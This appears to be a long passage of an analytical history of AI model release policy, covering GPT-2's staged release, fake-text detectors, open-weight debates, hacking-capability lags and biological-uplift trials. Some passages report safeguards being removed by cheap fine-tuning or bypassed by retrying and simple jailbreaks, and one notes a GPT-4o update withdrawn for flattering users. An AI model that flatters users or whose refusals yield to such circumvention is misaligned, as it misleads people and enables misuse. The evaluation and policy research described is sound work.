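If platforms could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, releasing the model would carry less risk. OpenAI's simple detector from May, which counted words and pairs of words, distinguished the smallest model's text from human text with 88 per cent accuracy and the largest model's with 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These figures are for text sampled from all possible words, and the detector did better when the model sampled from only the 40 most likely words at each step. A stronger detector in November reached about 95 per cent on the largest model's text.

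Accuracy of 95 per cent is still too low for a filter working alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and that the detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would flag only 990 human posts. OpenAI thought a working system would need accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Attackers could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detection methods fell to 76 per cent.

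Middlebury's results suggest a more modest use for detectors. An existing detector missed most of the fine-tuned propaganda but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so investigators would have good reason to look closer at a network of accounts even if the detector flagged only one or two per cent of its posts. Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to keep relying on other clues, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

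### The replication and the Grover argument

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, rebuilt the full-size model in August 2019. They published its weights more than two months before OpenAI published its own. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, valued the computing Google provided at about $50,000. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran. They argued that if two beginners could do this, many others could too, and that releasing the model would help defenders.

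They also had to rebuild the training data, because OpenAI had withheld most of it. Their substitute stayed in use after the dispute, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported close to 500,000 downloads a month.

The replication cut the effective delay for the full-size model from nine months to about six. The delay may still have influenced other researchers. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, Leahy reasoned that even an imperfect copy might save someone computing time in building a better one. Such restraint works only while everyone holds back, and it ended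 when one copy was published.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that withholding models could harm defenders. The team had built Grover, a model that writes a fake news article to fit a given headline, author and website. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, readers' average rating for trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. The team then turned Grover into a detector, which told Grover's articles from human ones with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the best existing detectors. They concluded that if developers kept generators private, there would be "little recourse" against attackers who built their own.

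Size accounts for part of that result. The 92 per cent came from a detector with 1.5 billion parameters, while the other detectors had at most 355 million. Among detectors with 355 million, Grover's lead was about nine percentage points. In OpenAI's later tests, by contrast, the best detector used RoBERTa, a model not designed to write text, and it beat detectors of equal size built on GPT-2. That detector needed many samples of GPT-2's writing, which a developer can publish without publishing the weights, as OpenAI did in May. Samples are less useful against an attacker who has fine-tuned the model, because defenders without the weights cannot produce examples of what the altered version writes.

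The Grover team also withheld its largest model from the public at first. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers reports giving the weights to more than 30 research teams after checking each applicant's details. Zellers called the process slow and disliked having set its rules "in a completely unilateral way". The two camps' practices differed less than their arguments, since both restricted their strongest model for a time and shared it with selected researchers.

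### Needless publicity or a cheap rehearsal

Critics could point to how OpenAI handled the announcement. According to Zellers, it showed journalists the full model but gave researchers working on defences only a weaker one. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute, questioned in MIT Technology Review whether the fanfare had been necessary. The publicity may have done some harm, because OpenAI itself blamed press coverage for the talk of misuse on forums. If GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage, the delay also held up honest researchers needlessly.

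Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first objected to the delay, arguing that language models were not dangerous. When his own team later published a model in full, he said that such models did carry dangers and that researchers needed access to them to guard against misuse.

OpenAI defended the staged release by arguing that the field needed practice. Clark presented it as a precedent for stronger systems, and a weak model is sensible to practise on because mistakes do little harm. The release produced a template agreement, a public collection of machine-written text and some experience of how long negotiations take. It could not show that delay prevents misuse, because the absence of visible attacks was equally consistent with the model being harmless. That explanation seems more likely, since the 774-million-parameter model, which readers found almost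 as credible as the full one, had been public since August without any visible attack.

The fears were better founded for later models. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looked back wryly on the "wild-eyed technologists" of 2019 and their "very confident claims". Clark compares forecasting AI's risks to trading shares, since someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when, in a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). The automated phishing that OpenAI feared in 2019 worked in Heiding and colleagues' experiment five years later. By then, according to Willison (2024) in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 for about $20.

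A staged release can also fail before researchers have had time to study the model's effects. In 2022, Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives this example and notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

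### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute cited "responsible disclosure", the computer security practice of reporting software flaws privately before making them public. OpenAI used the term for its decision, while Gokaslan objected that such delays often last only about a month. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, questioned the comparison with computer security in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

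Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers little if they would have discovered the same thing anyway, or if they cannot understand and apply it. The attackers who gain most fall between these extremes, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers are in the zone depends on how much the researchers publish, which can vary along a scale of openness like the one in the 2018 report. Trained weights, for example, mainly help attackers who cannot afford the computing needed to train a model. A state could probably have trained its own model without GPT-2's weights, and a novice could have done little with them, so those who gained most would be people such as spammers with moderate programming skills.

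Disclosing a danger helps defenders if they did not already know of it, enough people will work on a solution, a good solution exists, and that solution can spread easily. Software flaws largely meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Publishing a flaw also helps attackers less, because they might well have found it themselves.

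Publishing a flaw can help defenders less when the flaw is hard to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which had to be done one lock at a time, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

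Shevlane and Dafoe thought many misuses of AI resembled the locks more than the software. Many exploit social habits rather than code, as Brundage and colleagues had noted of cloned voices. In 2019 criminals telephoned a company using a fake of its chief executive's voice. Even a program that recognised such voices might be hard to use, because someone would have to monitor private calls and deal with false alarms. Large platforms such as Facebook, which would have to defend against fake text, also employed many AI researchers and were likely to make the relevant discoveries themselves. Defenders would then learn less from publication than attackers would.

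They also rejected the argument that withholding is pointless because someone else will publish. If every group reasons this way, everyone publishes, so they advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This only partly answers Gokaslan and Cohen, because a rule for the whole field needs a way to get people to follow it, and none existed in 2019.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not estimate the size of that fraction or consider the wider benefits of open science. Their reasoning also depends on what a model does. Programmers can repair the software flaws that a model finds, so a short delay, of the kind companies tried in 2026, has a clearer purpose for such a model than it had for GPT-2.

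### Publication norms, 2019–2021

The dispute led to several attempts at common rules. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and research groups, held a discussion of publication norms, and in June they began a joint project. Salesforce tried a process based on that project when deciding whether to publish the language model CTRL. Zellers suggested letting peer reviewers study the code of a smaller model and vote on whether to release the full weights.

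The rules that followed were milder. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, including possible harms. A year later it replaced the statement with questions in a checklist. The Partnership on AI recommended in 2021 that researchers describe the possible consequences of their work, that research leaders review those consequences earlier in a project, and that conferences consider them in peer review.

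These measures made it more normal to write about misuse, but discussing misuse in a finished paper does not restrict access to the model. They also dealt with research papers while the most capable models were becoming commercial products. OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and from 2020 sold access to it through its own servers.

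## 2020–2026: hosted models, open weights and the argument over withholding

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Sales would pay for research, few customers had the computers to run so large a model, and OpenAI could cut off harmful uses. Google later sold access to its leading models in the same way, as did Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

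### Using a model without holding it

A provider that hosts a model can log requests, limit them and close accounts. It can also change the model for all users at once, whether to repair a safeguard that users have found a way around or to withdraw a new version that behaves badly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model flatter its users.

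This control also causes problems for honest users. In March 2023 OpenAI gave less than a week's notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. OpenAI kept access open for researchers after they complained, but if they had had the weights, they could have kept using the model without asking.

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) turned the practice into a general proposal. Participants in the GPT-2 dispute had treated a model as information to publish or withhold, but Shevlane pointed out that it is also a tool, which people can use without owning a copy. Under structured access, the developer restricts what users may do and prevents them from getting around the restrictions by altering or reverse-engineering the model. Shevlane favoured cloud services because software on a user's own computer offers weak protection against this.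 The proposal develops the 2018 report's idea of central access licensing, and both fail once outsiders have a comparable model.

### How the weights spread

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and thousands of people could download them. Within two weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and a team at Stanford University had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions, using another model's answers as examples (a form of distillation).

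Meta had vetted its users but given them copies of the model, so one careless or disloyal recipient was enough to spread it to people Meta had not vetted. OpenAI had feared the same with GPT-2's research partners. A company that hosts its model can close a rule-breaker's account, but Meta could only ask websites to remove the files.

Most later open-weight models came from deliberate releases. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that forbade certain uses but could not prevent them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China, Mistral in France and, from August 2025, OpenAI also published weights. Developers benefited commercially because outsiders improve a popular open model and build products around it. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, added a security argument. He argued that hostile states are good at espionage and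 a model fits on a thumb drive, so keeping weights secret may mainly deprive small companies and universities of access.

### Why a release is final

A model learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training, from relatively few examples, so anyone with the weights can remove this behavior with further training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed this with the largest Llama 2 chat model in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training* (2023). They spent less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Misuse classifiers are even easier to avoid, because anyone running their own copy can leave them out.

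The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, encountered few refusals when it measured the hacking ability of open models in 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

A developer that finds a problem in a published model can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies still work. Wrongly publishing a model is therefore irreversible, while a developer that wrongly withholds one can publish it a year later, having lost a year of benefits.

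### Whether to withhold

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the fullest early case for withholding in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open-source software had done great good and did not object to publishing most models, but they argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Defenders of open software usually argue that many people inspect the code and fix its flaws. A dangerous ability in a model is usually harder to fix, because nobody can trace it to a particular line of code, and the fix would not reach an attacker's copy.

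Seger and colleagues also proposed ways to get some of the benefits of openness without publishing weights. Outside auditors could get deeper access than ordinary customers, developers could release models in stages, and the public could have a say in how companies develop and use them.

Supporters of open weights point first to a limit of these substitutes, which is that an auditor with privileged access still depends on the company's permission. Kapoor and colleagues list wider gains in innovation, competition and transparency, and argue that open weights let many people, rather than a few companies, decide which uses are acceptable. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, describes uses that large companies have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased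 cassava leaves on phones with no signal.

Many of these examples involve small or specialised models, which Seger and colleagues would also publish. The disagreement is about the most capable models, where Kapoor and colleagues' main reply was that nobody had shown the danger. They found that most studies of misuse had examined only part of the question. For example, a study might show that an open model could write something harmful, but not check whether a search engine or a closed model would have helped just as much. They judged the research on cyberattacks and biological weapons insufficient to determine how much risk open models added.

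Insufficient evidence of risk does not show that a release is safe, though. This matters more when the developer cannot undo the release, because evidence from real attacks would arrive only afterwards.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, took a middle position in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and act if a model crossed one. This plan can prevent harm only if the government acts before the weights are public. Testing closed models can help because it gives some warning of what open models will soon be able to do.

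The argument became a national dispute in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. The model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and US officials considered acting against Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign but also opposed a ban. He pointed out that banning American businesses from using Chinese weights would hardly affect attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

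Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells hosted access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open ones. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House was still considering a ban in late August, but Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated one and decided against it.

### The marginal-risk test applied to GLM-5.3

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low. Their six-step test can now lead to a different answer, as it can for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026.

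The threat here is a criminal with modest skills who wants to break into a company's network. After finding a flaw, the attacker still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control.

Before GLM-5.3, a criminal could already have downloaded Kimi K3. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks. The best closed models achieved it in 20 on average, with their safeguards turned off for the test. The public versions of those models have safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) could not get past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models with simple techniques in simulated tests.

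The third step covers existing defences. Companies fix flaws, watch their networks and limit what one stolen account can reach. The simulated networks that AISI and CAISI use have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there may fail against a well-defended company.

Fasano and colleagues found evidence of added risk in GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits without human help. They also found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai. But Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model more than doubled its predecessor's results on exploitation benchmarks.

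The fifth question is how easily defenders can respond. They can run GLM-5.3 themselves and fix the flaws it finds, but publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox before the fixes reached users.

There is evidence that the model considerably increases what a modestly skilled attacker can do, but no benchmark measures how many criminals will use it or how many would have succeeded without it. The two sides now disagree about whether attacks will increase by more than defenders can handle, which the evidence does not show.

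Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also let vetted security partners evaluate the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Partners could find some flaws in two weeks, but most users would need much longer to receive repairs.

### Defending society instead of restricting models

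Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model that writes an email asking an employee to click a link cannot detect whether the link leads to a training course or a fake login page. The employer's email filter, the browser and the login system have more information, including the sender, the address behind the link and the device trying to log in. These defences also work whichever model the attacker used, or if the attacker used none.

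Narayanan and Kapoor also object to relying on restriction because keeping a capability from spreading requires every capable developer in the world to cooperate, and the number of such developers grows as training gets cheaper. They add that a society that depends on a few companies' safeguards may neglect its other defences, leaving it badly exposed when one safeguard fails or one set of weights leaks. They prefer resilience, which includes strengthening existing protections and helping defenders use AI.

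*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* sorts such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. In the case of cloned-voice fraud, a law might punish the fraudster, a bank might call the customer back before making a large transfer, and an insurer might repay the victim. According to the paper, restrictions on models are useful for gaining time but will become harder to maintain as more people can build a given capability.

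Supporters of restriction can answer that some attacks are hard to defend against at any point. In their open letter of July 2026, the companies suggested that broad access to capabilities helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely, and that his main worry was biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccination campaign takes years even when it goes well. Tests of how much models help with biological weapons bear directly on this claim. The argument is much weaker for email fraud, where a bank can add a check within weeks.

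Software falls between these cases because repairs exist, but people have to write, test and install them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge of critical flaws in October 2026 that strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert saw this strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs, but expected reported flaws to keep rising for a long time before levelling off. Downstream defence also costs money, and small businesses, the ones Brundage and colleagues thought most exposed in 2018, still have the least to spend.

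### How far open models trail

How long withholding can work depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Most measurements made in 2026 found a gap of two to eight months, which fits the earlier estimate of less than a year.

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to find the first closed model that reached the same test score. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index and found that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag in days, using another general index. Two other estimates deal with particular models. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks models by hacking ability.

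| Source | Open model, with month of release in 2026 | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Five fields, including hacking and mathematics | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April), GLM-5.2 (June) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | General | 64 days |
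| Raschka | Amazon Ergo (December) | General | 175 days |

The choice of tests explains some of the spread. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI found a lag of eight months. It fixed its list of tests before seeing the results and included some non-public tests, which a developer could not have trained for. Estimates that rely on public benchmarks may therefore understate how far behind open models are.

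The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day an open model comes out and grows until the next one comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed.

A general index can also hide differences between abilities. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind by Raschka's count, but in AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. A government worried about hacking should pay more attention to the AISI result. That result could not reassure it for long, though, because GLM-5.3 came out about a month after Kimi K3's weights.

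AISI found that open models' lag in hacking had narrowed from between six and ten months for models released in most of 2025 to between four and seven months in mid-2026. Open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but at that price an attacker or defender can afford many more attempts.

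The most direct evidence on withholding comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected defenders in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues reported in September that GLM-5.3 had made strong hacking abilities available to anyone, which gave the defenders a head start of about five months. This matters even if the two models are not equally good, because an attacker only needs one that is good enough.

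Whether five months is useful depends on how defenders use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they need 180 days to secure a widely used program: 60 to find the flaws, 30 to write and test repairs, and 90 to get the repairs to nearly every customer. If an open model with the same ability appears after 150 days, most customers are already safe and the slowest are exposed for a month. If it appears after 64 days, programmers have barely started on the repairs. Defences that take years, such as replacing old equipment in power stations or developing vaccines, would not be ready in either case.

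The lag could lengthen if Chinese developers had fewer chips or could no longer use distillation, or if companies stopped publishing their best weights. It could also shrink when a developer gets more out of a model it already has. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and all its gains came from further training. AISI was uncertain whether the lag would change. Governments that plan around a lag of four to seven months should therefore treat that figure as an estimate that may soon be out of date.

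### Making open weights safer

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning dangerous abilities in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering added less than one per cent to the training compute, and the models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

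The researchers then acted as attackers and tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. This makes sense because ordinary safety training teaches a model to withhold information it has learned, while filtering keeps the model from learning it in the first place.

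Filtering has clear limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. They were also small by 2026 standards, and a larger model may be able to infer more of the missing information from the science that remains. An attacker with the removed documents and enough computing power can train the model further on them.

Another approach is to build refusals that survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported progress on this. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues) found that small changes in how an attacker retrained a model could defeat such protections. A safeguard for open weights has to withstand every method anyone tries later, including those its designers didn't think to test.

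OpenAI took a different precaution with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added little to what other open models could do in biology, so OpenAI published the weights. This kind of test is a better guide to the risk of misuse than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests. But it measures what attackers could do with the methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist.

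Amodei has also pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training. Such methods generally aim to concentrate dangerous knowledge in one part of a model, which the developer can remove before release. A developer could therefore train one model, offer vetted users the full version and publish the reduced one.

All these methods work better against some dangers than others. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses without making a model much worse at writing letters or explaining history. Hacking ability is harder to remove because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which is one of the main things customers want. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than expected as the company scaled up the training that also made it better at coding.

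## 2023–2026: tests of whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons

The 2018 report on malicious use barely covered biological weapons, but by 2025 AI companies and governments ranked them among the most important AI risks to study. In between, the COVID-19 pandemic showed how much damage a new disease can do, and chatbots that could answer a scientist's questions reached the public. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) treats COVID-19 as an example of only a moderate pandemic.

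A contagious disease keeps spreading after its release, so one successful attack could harm far more people than a chemical weapon, which mainly harms those near it. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and 70 per cent thought that AI meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. They worried most about biology that could start a pandemic, ahead of chemical attacks, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Most of the research has also given biological weapons priority over chemical ones.

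An unlikely danger can still rank as the most serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups try to start a pandemic each decade, that each has a one in a thousand chance of success, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 a decade, although about 99 decades in 100 would pass without a successful attack. A model that raised each group's chance by 40 per cent would add 4,000 expected deaths a decade, and nobody could detect the change by counting attacks. Researchers therefore test whether models help people with parts of the work of making a weapon.

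### Knowing, planning and doing

Tests of AI and biology measure knowledge with exam questions, planning by having experts grade written plans, and laboratory skill by watching whether people can do the work with harmless materials. A person may know how a virus infects a cell but be unable to plan an experiment, or may write a sound plan but spoil the experiment through clumsy handling.

Much of the argument concerns tacit knowledge, skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. If a lack of this knowledge is the main obstacle to making a weapon, a model that passes every written exam may add little danger.

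### Two planning studies from January 2024

Mouton and colleagues, at the research institute RAND, asked twelve teams of three people to plan a biological attack. The teams worked on four invented scenarios for seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per person. Some had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts rated how workable each plan was, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". But a team's score depended heavily on who was in it, and with so few teams the study could have detected only a very large effect.

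OpenAI ran a larger controlled study with GPT-4, using 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts' version would not refuse dangerous questions. Graders marked the answers out of ten, and access to the model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) called this "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

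Both studies tested models from 2023, so they say little about current ones, but later studies kept their internet-only comparison group.

### 2025: a virology exam and a precautionary decision

The non-profit SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. It covers problems that come up in virology laboratories but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Specialists averaged 22.1 per cent, even though they could search the internet and answered questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and outscored 94 per cent of them.

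The specialists' score looks worse than it is because they get credit for a question only if they judge every one of its several statements correctly. If a question has five statements and each judgement is independent, someone who is right about 74 per cent of statements will get 22 per cent of questions right, and someone who is right about 85 per cent will get 44 per cent. The model scored twice as high as the specialists, but its advantage in judging a single statement may therefore be much smaller.

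The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for the language model Beam, says the test measures relevant virology knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. *Human uplift trials* listed no such trial at the other six companies it assessed.

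With groups this small, each average was uncertain by about 13 percentage points, and a good written plan does not show that its author could carry it out. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) states that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help its policy was meant to prevent. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards, though it had not concluded that the model was dangerous.

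OpenAI reasoned similarly two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse and act on a user's behalf, as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Such caution makes sense when the possible harm is so large, but it means a company's announcement of stricter safeguards is weak evidence that its model is dangerous.

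### 2026: novices at a computer

Two trials of novices came out in February 2026, and their headline results point in different directions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of written and programming tasks. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having access to AI models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each, either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

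People with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Part of the measured uplift may therefore come from people copying a model's answer, and sometimes making it worse. Only ten people answered the written questions, some participants had experience evaluating language models, and everyone knew which condition they were in. A few participants also found some of the questions online.

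AISI reported a gap of similar size in December 2025, finding that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus.

### 2026: novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without misuse classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a kind of virus common in gene therapy research.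 They received goals and a list of materials but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

Four people with models (5.2 per cent of that group) completed all three core tasks in the sequence, compared with five people without models (6.6 per cent). Taken alone, this result suggests that the models did not help.

The other measurements were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, the easiest of the three core tasks, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the internet group completed each of 21 steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they combined the data from all tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access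 to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

### How a trial can miss a real effect

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial by assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The tasks turned out to be far harder than the researchers or the survey respondents expected, and with so few successes, chance could easily hide a difference. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, an average of nine or ten people in the model group would have finished instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

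The design also makes help with a single task hard to detect in the final result. If models raised success at growing cells by a quarter, as they appeared to, and changed nothing else, the share of people who finished all three tasks could rise by at most a quarter, or about one extra person in a group of 76.

The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 had a very large effect, at least for beginners who had to work out for themselves how to use them, but it does not rule out that the models gave some help.

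### Why the written tests and the laboratory disagree

Experts write the exam questions and include the relevant facts and the right technical terms. A beginner whose cell culture is dying may not know which facts matter, what to ask next, or how to tell a good answer from a bad one. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture to them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that watching somebody work teaches some skills better than text does.

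Many commentators took the laboratory result as proof that hands-on skill was the main barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation by reading participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked at a task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, work out how to join them, and then join them by hand. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had chosen correctly but only 12 succeeded, which made the handwork look like the obstacle.

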